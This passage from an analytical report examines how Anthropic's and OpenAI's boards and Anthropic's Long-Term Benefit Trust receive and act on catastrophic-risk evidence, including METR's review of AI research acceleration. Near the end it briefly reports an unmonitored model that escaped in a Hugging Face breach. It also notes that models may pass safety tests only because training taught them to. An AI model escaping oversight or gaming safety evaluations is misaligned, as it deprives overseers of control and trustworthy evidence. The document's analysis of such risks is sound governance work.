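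This concession matters because the one contested seat gives the trust its majority. If the three directors elected in the general vote support a release, the trust can stop it only if all four of its own directors oppose it. The trust can choose only three of those four without risking an employee vote, the same number as the founders can choose.

Even if the trustees succeed in replacing a director, customers may already have the model, because removing the director, finding a successor and perhaps holding an employee vote could take weeks. The new director must also exercise independent judgment, and might decide after reading the evidence that the release was right. The trustees cannot remove a director whom the founders elected.

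### Changing or ending the trust

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this last route a failsafe that protected stockholders against the trustees, and said the required supermajority would grow over time.

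For years the public did not know how large the supermajority had to be. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, quotes a clause requiring 85% of the general vote, excluding the trust's own stock, or a combination of majorities within separate groups of stockholders. The analysis questioned whether this was the failsafe Anthropic had described, and suggested that the real one might be in the trust agreement. After two years of amendments, loops similarly concluded that any failsafe had to be in the agreement, because the charter of September 2026 gave other stockholders no way to override the trust and required the trust's consent to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock.

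Anthropic published the trust agreement on 26 October 2026 by filing it with its share registration, after loops had called for its publication on 7 October. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties have to agree. These accounts are compatible, because an outside investor would find it hard to bring founders and employees together, but the two groups work in the same company and may well want the same thing.

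The founders' new share also affects any failsafe that depends on the general vote. If the founders' votes count, nobody can reach a supermajority without them, because everyone else has only 49.9%. With an 85% threshold, for example, the founders would have 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A stockholders, or about 70% of the Class A votes. A rule that Morley and colleagues presented as protection for stockholders would then benefit the founders most.

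A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees do nothing, so enforcing the agreement depends on who else can go to court. Sharma reports that the trustees, the company and the founders' company can all sue to enforce it. Other investors can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that much until the case ends. The 10% calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

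That threshold is enormous. Amazon and Google together hold 28% of the company in nonvoting stock, so the voting shares make up at most 72%. At the offering's valuation of $1.5 trillion, an investor or group would need up to

10% × 72% × $1.5 trillion = $108 billion

of stock. A suit over the directors' balancing duty requires only $2 million. In practice, the parties who could sue over a passive trust are the trustees themselves and the company and founders they are meant to check. At OpenAI, by contrast, two state attorneys general can enforce the company's commitments.

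According to the Reuters report, Anthropic said in its filing that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if somebody else obtained the Class T share. But a new holder with no interest in safety could elect directors who interpreted those provisions loosely.

### The designers' case

Anthropic's argument for the trust starts with people who have no contract with the company. The general public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe but, unlike customers, suppliers and employees, cannot negotiate terms that reflect the risks it bears. Anthropic expects AI to have unusually large effects on people outside such contracts and thinks that laws and social norms have not caught up with those effects.

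On this argument, ordinary corporate law does little to protect outsiders because directors answer only to stockholders and are often paid in shares. Public benefit corporation status permits directors to protect outsiders but gives them no personal reason to do so. The trust is meant to give them that reason. Anthropic calls it "a different kind of stockholder", one whose approval a director needs and that gains nothing from a higher share price.

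The trust's designers meant to keep the trustees out of most decisions. Anthropic said it did not expect them to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy, where it thought profit and public benefit seldom conflict. The trustees would focus on extreme events. For example, Anthropic said the trust could make sure the company's leaders had an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, since they might otherwise put being first to market above everything else.

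There are good reasons for this division of work. Part-time trustees would know less about a particular model than directors do, and requiring both bodies' consent for every release would slow the company even when there was no danger. The power to appoint directors can also influence the board without a confrontation. If the trustees say they care about test results, directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to ask for those results. OpenAI's directors used their strongest power suddenly in 2023 and lost, whereas Anthropic's trustees could shift the board gradually by filling a vacancy with a sceptic.

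The design depends on trustees noticing when they should act and being willing to do so. Kevin Frazier, the law and AI specialist at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that it was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He added that the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission but also raise questions about the trustees' independence.

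### Is the trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, made the best-known case against the trust, mainly that stockholders might be able to override the trustees. Anthropic had disclosed that a supermajority could do so, but had not published the size of the supermajority required or the trust agreement. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the trust was a strong safeguard or had little real power.

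Events since then have weakened this argument. The trust has the right to elect four directors, its agreement is public, and the two technology companies with the largest stakes cannot vote to abolish it. Trustees who are determined and united can change who governs the company, so "powerless" is too strong a word.

The offering reduced investors' chance of overriding the trust, but it also gave the founders a majority of the general vote for as long as enough of them stay. The company's employees can settle a dispute over the designated seat. The trust is therefore better protected against outside investors than against Anthropic's own leadership. This protection would help much more in a shareholder revolt against a cautious chief executive than in a case where the chief executive dismisses a warning that the trustees believe.

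### Slow appointments

Critics have also accused the trust of leaving seats empty. Two of its five original trustees, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had left by April 2024. Matheny left because of a possible conflict of interest, and Christiano left to lead work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. According to a later edit to the 2024 essay, the trust had replaced neither of them by the end of May. Shah is the only original trustee who remains.

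The empty board seat is more serious because it leaves the trust's three directors facing three from outside the trust. A vote on a disputed release could therefore tie, when four Class T directors would have won it. The seat had been vacant for about five months when Anthropic filed for its offering, and during that time the board had to approve the most important financial step in the company's history. In a footnote, loops urged the trust to fill the seat promptly.

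A long search may be reasonable. Anthropic sells to many companies and competes with others, so an experienced executive without a conflict of interest may be hard to find. loops presumed that Kreps resigned because of such a conflict. But the trustees knew in May that they had lost their majority, and they have no more important job than electing directors.

### Expertise in AI safety

Anthropic's share filing describes the trust as made up of people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four present trustees clearly cover the last three fields, but none made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Christiano, a founding trustee, had by contrast started an organisation devoted to AI safety research. He now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, where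 he helps to oversee Anthropic's main rival.

Anthropic says that the trust needs many kinds of knowledge because AI will affect many parts of life. In announcing Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) said that it chose trustees for expertise in a wide range of areas, and Daniela Amodei said that Bernanke would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. She said that Stubbs had followed the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Stubbs was one of the astronomers who found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which few of their colleagues had expected. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence.

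Experience outside AI can help trustees assess disputed claims of risk. A physicist who has defended a surprising measurement may be better at questioning a disputed test than an AI researcher who shares the company's assumptions. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through a financial crisis that most experts had failed to predict. Trustees also spend much of their time judging people, which does not require technical training.

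The lack of a specialist would matter most when the trustees had to decide whether a director had acted recklessly or had chosen sensibly between two groups of experts. They could hire advisers, but they would need to know what to ask. If they asked Anthropic's own researchers to explain, they would depend on the people whose judgment was in question. One trustee with long experience of testing advanced models would reduce this problem considerably, and the trust could appoint one to its vacant seat.

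### A trustee who joined management

In August 2026, Cuéllar left the trust, which is supposed to check Anthropic's leaders, to join them as the company's first chief global affairs officer. His move raises a question about the trust's independence. The trust also lost someone with directly relevant experience. Anthropic had welcomed him partly because he co-led a California working group on advanced AI models.

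The company stresses that trustees hold no Anthropic equity and are independent of its managers and investors. Cuéllar left the trust when he took the job, so he did not hold both positions at once, and there is no evidence that he was lenient with management while he was a trustee. But a rule against owning shares covers only a trustee's current finances. Trustees who hope Anthropic will later offer them a senior post have a reason to avoid quarrels with the people who would make the offer. A waiting period of two or three years between leaving the trust and joining the company would make the promise of financial disinterest more convincing.

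One-year terms create a similar pressure from inside the trust. If the trustees decide renewals by majority, as they do new appointments, a trustee who is often in the minority can lose their seat within months. Longer terms would make it easier for a trustee to raise an alarm alone.

### No public disagreement with management

The trust is not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's management. No trustee has publicly criticised a release, and the trust has not announced that it removed a director or refused to approve a risk report. Its visible actions have been appointments, which the company has welcomed.

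This silence has several possible explanations. Trustees may have raised objections privately and persuaded managers to change their plans, in which case the trust would be working as its designers hoped. They may have agreed with every important decision, or they may not have heard about the ones they would have opposed. These explanations have very different implications for safety, but outsiders cannot tell them apart.

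The offering has made the trust's rules much easier to study, because Anthropic has published the agreement. But the public has no minutes of the trustees' meetings, record of their votes or account of their advice. When loops wrote in October 2026, the trust had no duty to make its own public filings. Nobody has given evidence about Anthropic's trustees comparable to Kolter's testimony about his committee at OpenAI.

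## What boards are told about risk

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, evidence that a model is dangerous normally reaches the chief executive before it reaches the directors. In 2023, OpenAI's directors relied on Altman to tell them about safety reviews, and came to believe that he had misled them. Both companies now have written rules for reporting risk, and several laws also require reports. In November 2026, an outside evaluator published a check of one of Anthropic's reports. That check is the best evidence so far of how accurate such reports are.

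### The path of a risk report at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the company's rules for assessing catastrophic risk. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, a risk report goes through four stages:

1. The company's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft, and trusted outsiders usually do so too. The specialists may revise it in response.
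3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

Directors and trustees therefore receive most reports after management has made its decision, and must approve only those that rely on the argument about other companies' AI. The directors could still overrule management, but by then the model may be in use. Anthropic also considered having directors approve tests in advance, but decided in October 2024 that this was impractical because the most accurate tests changed too often.

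The directors appear to get the full text. Anthropic may redact the public version and the one that goes to most staff, for reasons that include trade secrets, legal obligations, privacy and public safety. It must disclose each redaction in the public version and tries to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report, whereas before July all staff with ordinary clearance did. The internal feedback may be the most useful part of the package for a director, since it can include objections that the specialists rejected.

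Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each new model, and the report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic's policy does not specify when directors receive these analyses.

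Suppose Anthropic publishes a risk report on 1 March. On 1 April its testers find signs that a model used only inside the company can sabotage research without anyone noticing. If the company's specialists conclude on 15 April that this significantly increases risk, Anthropic has until 15 May to publish an analysis. If they conclude that it does not, Anthropic can leave the finding until its next risk report, due by 1 September. Managers might well tell the directors in April, but the policy does not require them to. The delay also depends on the specialists' judgement of significance, which a sceptical director might want to question.

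In its policy, Anthropic promises the trustees regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards. It makes no similar promise to the board, so the trustees could hear about a problem before the directors they elected.

### Outside review of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic must commission a full outside review of a risk report if the report both covers a model that the company has concluded is past its capability threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that the redactions are that heavy.

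The first condition is weak in a dispute about the threshold itself. If managers wrongly conclude that a model has not reached the threshold, they also conclude that no outsider has to check their work. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to correct this by requesting a public or private review of all or part of any report. The trust must also approve the reviewers, whereas Anthropic only has to consult the board about them. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested a review of the report that Anthropic published in August 2026.

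The reviewers of a report cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a version with almost nothing removed, within a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Directors might therefore have a report for 37 days before they see an independent review. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

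### The path at OpenAI

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff compiled one report on what a model could do and another on the safeguards against misuse. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees, reviewed both reports and recommended what to do. The chief executive or a person he designated then made the decision. The board could reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee could review it and demand more information.

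The framework set no deadline for informing the SSC and did not require the committee's approval for every release. OpenAI's unpublished contract with its parent foundation may be stricter. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that a model must pass a review before moving from research to staff use, and another before release. It now prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These could help directors a good deal, because a written argument is easier to question than a table of test scores.

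Under the companies' written rules, Anthropic's directors receive specified documents after the decision, while the members of OpenAI's committee have stronger powers but may need to ask for the information they want. The committee's requests for more data have delayed releases, according to Kolter, so its members must see at least some evidence before a model is released.

### Staff who want to go around management

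An employee who thinks a risk report is wrong may not trust the people who approved it. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches of its rules anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one of the possible recipients must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect these employees from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

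This channel covers breaches of the policy. A researcher who believes that a test is falsely reassuring may have no breach to report, because the policy leaves such judgements to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The researcher's best route to the board is probably the internal feedback that accompanies the report. OpenAI's board set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, after the review of Altman's dismissal. The 2025 framework also let employees raise concerns about how the company was applying it.

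California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to give employees who assess or manage catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if they don't allege that anyone broke a rule. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. The law also protects these employees if they take their concerns to the state attorney general or federal authorities.

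Most of the other reports required by law go to governments:

| Rule | What the company reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, internal use | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The same office, or another appropriate authority if people are in danger |
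| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | A state office |
| EU code of practice | A safety and security report on each of the most capable models, before it goes on the European market | The European Commission's AI Office |

None of the reports in the table has to go to directors first. The EU code, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, does call for a board committee or another independent body to oversee the largest risks. Directors could also ask for a copy of everything the company sends to a regulator. This would take almost no effort, and it would show whether managers describe a risk the same way to the regulator and the board.

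SB 53's rule on employee reports may therefore matter most to directors. Receiving a packet of these reports every quarter would make it much harder for directors facing an oversight claim to argue that they had not known about a warning. The rule does not help when a danger arises and causes harm between two packets.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had an unusual chance to compare Anthropic's reporting with the evidence behind it when its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use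 of its models for the work.

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for catastrophic risk because models that help build their successors could improve faster than anyone can test them or write safeguards for them. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to compare the rise in models' scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

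Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies' models may be better tuned to the tests.

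After weighing evidence that included material it could not publish, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

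Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change in the pace of AI progress. Adding the newest internal models made a lasting acceleration look more likely. A director who judged progress by the company's product launches would have missed this evidence.

METR's access had limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not request or receive hands-on access to unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact anything not already public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers speed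 up.

That reason for the redactions is plausible, since a recipe for faster AI research is valuable to competitors and could be dangerous in itself. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own. But outsiders still have to trust METR on much of the argument. Anthropic's directors can use their inspection rights to see the removed evidence.

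### What a director would have believed in August

In the public version of its risk report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on a doubling in the rate of progress, so a director who read only the public version would have concluded that the company was still some way short of the threshold.

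According to Brinsa, the private version was much less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

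The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the true figure would have an almost even chance of being above 2. Anthropic expected its estimate to be a little high, so it would have put the chance lower, perhaps at a third. The public wording accurately reported the central estimate, but a director could easily have taken it to mean that the true figure was unlikely to be above 2.

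In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A director relying on Anthropic's August report would therefore have judged the immediate danger soundly but underestimated how close the company was to the threshold. Crossing it could have required a full outside review. On 10 November Anthropic said it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

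Anthropic's directors were probably better informed than the public, since the policy entitles them to the underlying report. But they would have had to notice the qualification in that report, and the published version alone is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A busy director might well rely on the summary, or on a few minutes with the chief executive.

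METR's main estimate compares the company's pace in October with its own past, while the August report compared the pace of research in July with what it would have been without AI. The estimate therefore doesn't directly test the report. AI could be speeding up research at a company whose pace stayed steady, if something else was slowing it down. METR's separate review of the report is the fairer comparison, and its criticism there was milder than "twice as fast" suggests.

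Even an accurate outside review may also cover models that the company has replaced by the time the review is published. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date that the August report described. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier rate, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in about seven and a half months.

In May, METR (2026) had raised similar doubts about Anthropic's February 2026 report, finding that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR considered weak evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. Such surveys can also overstate risk. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model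 made them about 12 times faster at their own work, six times METR's estimate for the improvement in the models.

The August report also corrected an earlier mistake. Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. After finding it, the company revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. This failure differs from the wording about a factor of two, where managers knew how uncertain the acceleration estimate was and a good question from a director would have brought that out. Nobody who reported to the directors knew about the gap in the filters, so nobody could have told them about it.

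### Own staff or outside reviewers

Anthropic's directors could try to close these gaps by relying on outside reviewers or hiring technical staff who work only for the board. Anthropic has invested mainly in reviewers. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees now work inside the company with access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though it can still require some redactions.

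These terms are clearly better than those for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report for METR. The reviewers saw only the internal report itself, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions. Outside reviewers can also compare companies, which a board's own staff cannot easily do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

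*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it accepts free use of models, which is worth money. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time. The paper predates METR's November findings, which were unwelcome enough to weaken the suggestion that METR would be lenient with its friends, but the objections about size and authority still hold.

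Funding is a problem with other evaluators as well. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators at Anthropic, though Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that the AI company would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

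Experts do not agree on how to measure the risk. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" safety is premature because there are no settled methods for testing whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a safety test because its training taught it to do well on such tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants companies to publish the evidence so that others can debate it. If Cotra is right, an outside review gives directors a second expert judgement, but they still need a way to choose between it and management's.

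This is the best argument for a small technical staff that answers to the board. Two or three specialists could read a whole risk report, tell directors where its conclusions depend on judgement, and ask managers for the figures behind a phrase like "not yet by a factor of 2". They could do this before a release, when an outside reviewer may still be waiting for the documents. Even ten people at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's committee, which appears to have no full-time staff, could benefit from the same help.

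A board's own staff would have weaknesses too. They would probably come from the same small circle of researchers as the people whose work they were checking, and might hope to return to a better job in management. If they were paid in shares, a delay would cost them money. Directors might also stop asking questions and accept whatever their advisers recommended. A handful of people also could not repeat every test, so they would probably have missed the gap in the filters.

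Directors seem to need both a staff and outside reviewers, but the staff should come first, because reviewers are most useful to someone who knows what to ask them and can judge the answer. It would also help if the board, or at Anthropic the trust, hired the reviewers itself. At US-listed companies, a committee of independent directors appoints the financial auditor, because managers should not choose the people who check their accounts. Anthropic's trust already has to approve reviewers of risk reports, which is a step in that direction.

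### The conversation in the boardroom

The published rules set out which documents directors should receive, but they do not show whether directors read them, how long they spent on them or whether anyone who disagreed with the report attended the meeting. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires managers to send the board internal feedback but does not give the people who wrote it a chance to explain their objections in person. A chief executive who introduces a report as routine could also influence directors more than the report's contents do.

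Anthropic has promised to hire an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The firm could confirm that the August report reached the board on time. It would not have to find out whether any director noticed that the company might already have passed a factor of two, because the policy limits the check to procedure.

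## How much evidence is needed to act

Directors who receive an accurate risk report still have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they delay a model. The law leaves that choice to them as long as they are informed and have no conflict of interest. They could apply any of four standards:

- Proof of danger: work continues unless somebody shows that the model is dangerous.
- Proof of safety: work stops until somebody shows that the model is safe enough.
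- A threshold fixed in advance: the company decides, before it has the model, which abilities will trigger stronger safeguards or a halt.
- Expected costs: the board compares the harm that a delay would probably prevent with what the delay would cost.

Who has to prove their case matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because that side then loses. Suppose an outside evaluator and management disagree about whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The board will release the model if it requires proof of danger, but hold it back if it requires proof of safety. A threshold settles the disagreement only if both sides accept the test used to decide whether the model has crossed it.

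If a board waited for conclusive proof of danger before acting, that proof might come only with the catastrophe itself. But if it insisted on complete proof of safety, it would never release a general-purpose model, because nobody can test every use of one.

### What the current policies require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version of July 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) both mix these standards.

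| Policy and situation | Operative words | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, most decisions | risks "justified by corresponding benefits" | Expected costs |
| Anthropic, when clearly ahead of rivals with a highly capable model | "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" | Proof of safety |
| OpenAI, model at the High threshold | safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | Threshold, then proof of safety |
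| OpenAI, model at the Critical threshold | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Threshold |

Anthropic has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, but it does not have to quantify either. At OpenAI, the evidence required depends largely on whether a model crosses a threshold. If it scores low enough on a set of automated tests, the company's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action, which is close to requiring proof of danger before acting. Above the threshold, managers have to show that their safeguards work.

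Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines how much assurance is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's framework, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. Anthropic concedes that two companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

Anthropic's directors have more influence over the standard of evidence than over individual models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A director who wants stricter evidence therefore has the best chance of getting it when the policy is being revised, before there is a finished model with a launch date.

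Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and deals with legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. OpenAI similarly addresses California and European Union requirements in a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*. A board could therefore depart from its company's voluntary policy without necessarily breaking the law.

### The expected-cost rule

A board that weighs expected costs should act when

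p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of catastrophe if the board does nothing, r is the share of that probability that the action removes, L is the loss from a catastrophe and C is the cost of acting.

The following figures are invented. A three-month delay to improve safeguards would cost $2 billion, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the improvements would remove 10% of the risk. The delay breaks even when

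p = $2 billion ÷ (10% × $1 trillion) = 2%.

Two directors can read the same reports, make no mistake in the arithmetic, and still vote differently on the delay. A doubtful director who puts the probability at 0.5% expects the delay to prevent $500 million of harm and votes against it, while a worried director who puts the probability at 5% expects it to prevent $5 billion and votes for it.

Under this rule, the two directors could also agree on how to vote if r were higher, even if they never agreed about p. If engineers found a safeguard that removed 50% of the risk for the same $2 billion, the break-even probability would fall to 0.4%, and both directors would vote for the delay.

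Directors also have to check what a published probability refers to. Paul Christiano's estimate of a 4% risk within a year, for example, covers the whole industry, so a director could not use it as p for a single model.

### Buying better evidence

Both directors might prefer to test the model further before voting. Suppose a new test would flag 80% of the models that would cause a catastrophe and 10% of those that would not. Each director can work out in advance how the result would change their estimate.

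| | Doubtful director | Worried director |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the test | 0.5% | 5% |
| Estimate after an alarm | 3.9% | 30% |
| Estimate after a clean result | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Value of the test | $193 million | $730 million |

After an alarm, both directors' estimates are above the break-even probability of 2%, so both vote for the delay. After a clean result, both estimates are below 2%, so both vote for release. The test therefore leads them to the same vote, although their estimates remain far apart.

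The two directors value the test for different reasons. It gives the doubtful director a chance to catch a danger they would otherwise have ignored. Without the test, the worried director would certainly pay $2 billion. With it, they expect only a 13.5% chance of paying, and that saving is worth more to them than the risk that the test misses a dangerous model.

If three months of delay cost $2 billion, one week costs about $154 million, so both directors should agree to a one-week test. A two-week test would cost about $308 million, and only the worried director would want it.

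The test's accuracy matters as much as its price. If it gave false alarms for 20% of harmless models, an alarm would raise the doubtful director's estimate to only 1.97%, just below break-even. The result could not change that director's vote, so even a free test would be of no use to them.

### When nobody agrees on the loss

The expected-cost rule works badly when directors disagree about L, and the two companies define extreme harm very differently. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems.

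With the same delay and the same 10% reduction in risk, the two directors vote the same way despite disagreeing about the probability if the loss is small or large enough. For a loss of $300 billion, the break-even probability is 6.7%, and both vote for release. For a loss of $10 trillion, it is 0.2%, and both vote for delay.

The rule gives extreme results when the risk is human extinction. A director who values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million gets a loss of $80,000 trillion and a break-even probability of 1 in 4 million. Nobody can tell a probability that small from one ten times smaller, so almost any frightening story would justify a delay. Counting future generations would lower the break-even probability further, but there is no agreed way to count them. A director who leaves extinction out because it is hard to price makes the opposite mistake, valuing the worst outcome at zero.

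### Capability thresholds

With a capability threshold, a company doesn't have to estimate how much harm a catastrophe would do or how likely it is. Testers measure what the model can do, and the company decides in advance how to respond to the results. OpenAI has High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat.

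Automated tests come first, with preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. The group decides by "holistic judgment", so people can still disagree about a test after they know the score.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra was its first model to meet a Critical threshold, the one for cybersecurity. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. But *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published two weeks before the announcement, still described the update as future work. OpenAI had set the threshold in advance but had not decided what safeguards a model beyond it would need.

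Thresholds can also move as models approach them. In April 2026, one of the two forms of Anthropic's threshold for automated research required AI progress at double the rate expected without significant help from AI. Since July, that form has also required progress at double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much. The company explained that AI's help might only offset a slowdown elsewhere, in which case progress would not necessarily accelerate. The reason is sensible, but the change made the threshold harder to reach, and it took effect five weeks before the August risk report, in which Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold. Directors asked to approve such a change could reasonably want an outside opinion first.

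A threshold also doesn't help if the company misjudges what the model can do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

### Safety cases

A safety case requires managers to argue that the system is safe instead of waiting for somebody to show that it is dangerous. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries, which used it before AI companies did.

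A safety case divides one main claim into smaller claims that evidence can support. For a new model, the main claim might be that releasing it will not make a biological attack by a novice significantly more likely. Three of the safeguards in OpenAI's framework could support that claim: the model refuses dangerous requests, monitors catch people who get around the refusals, and only trusted users receive a less restricted version.

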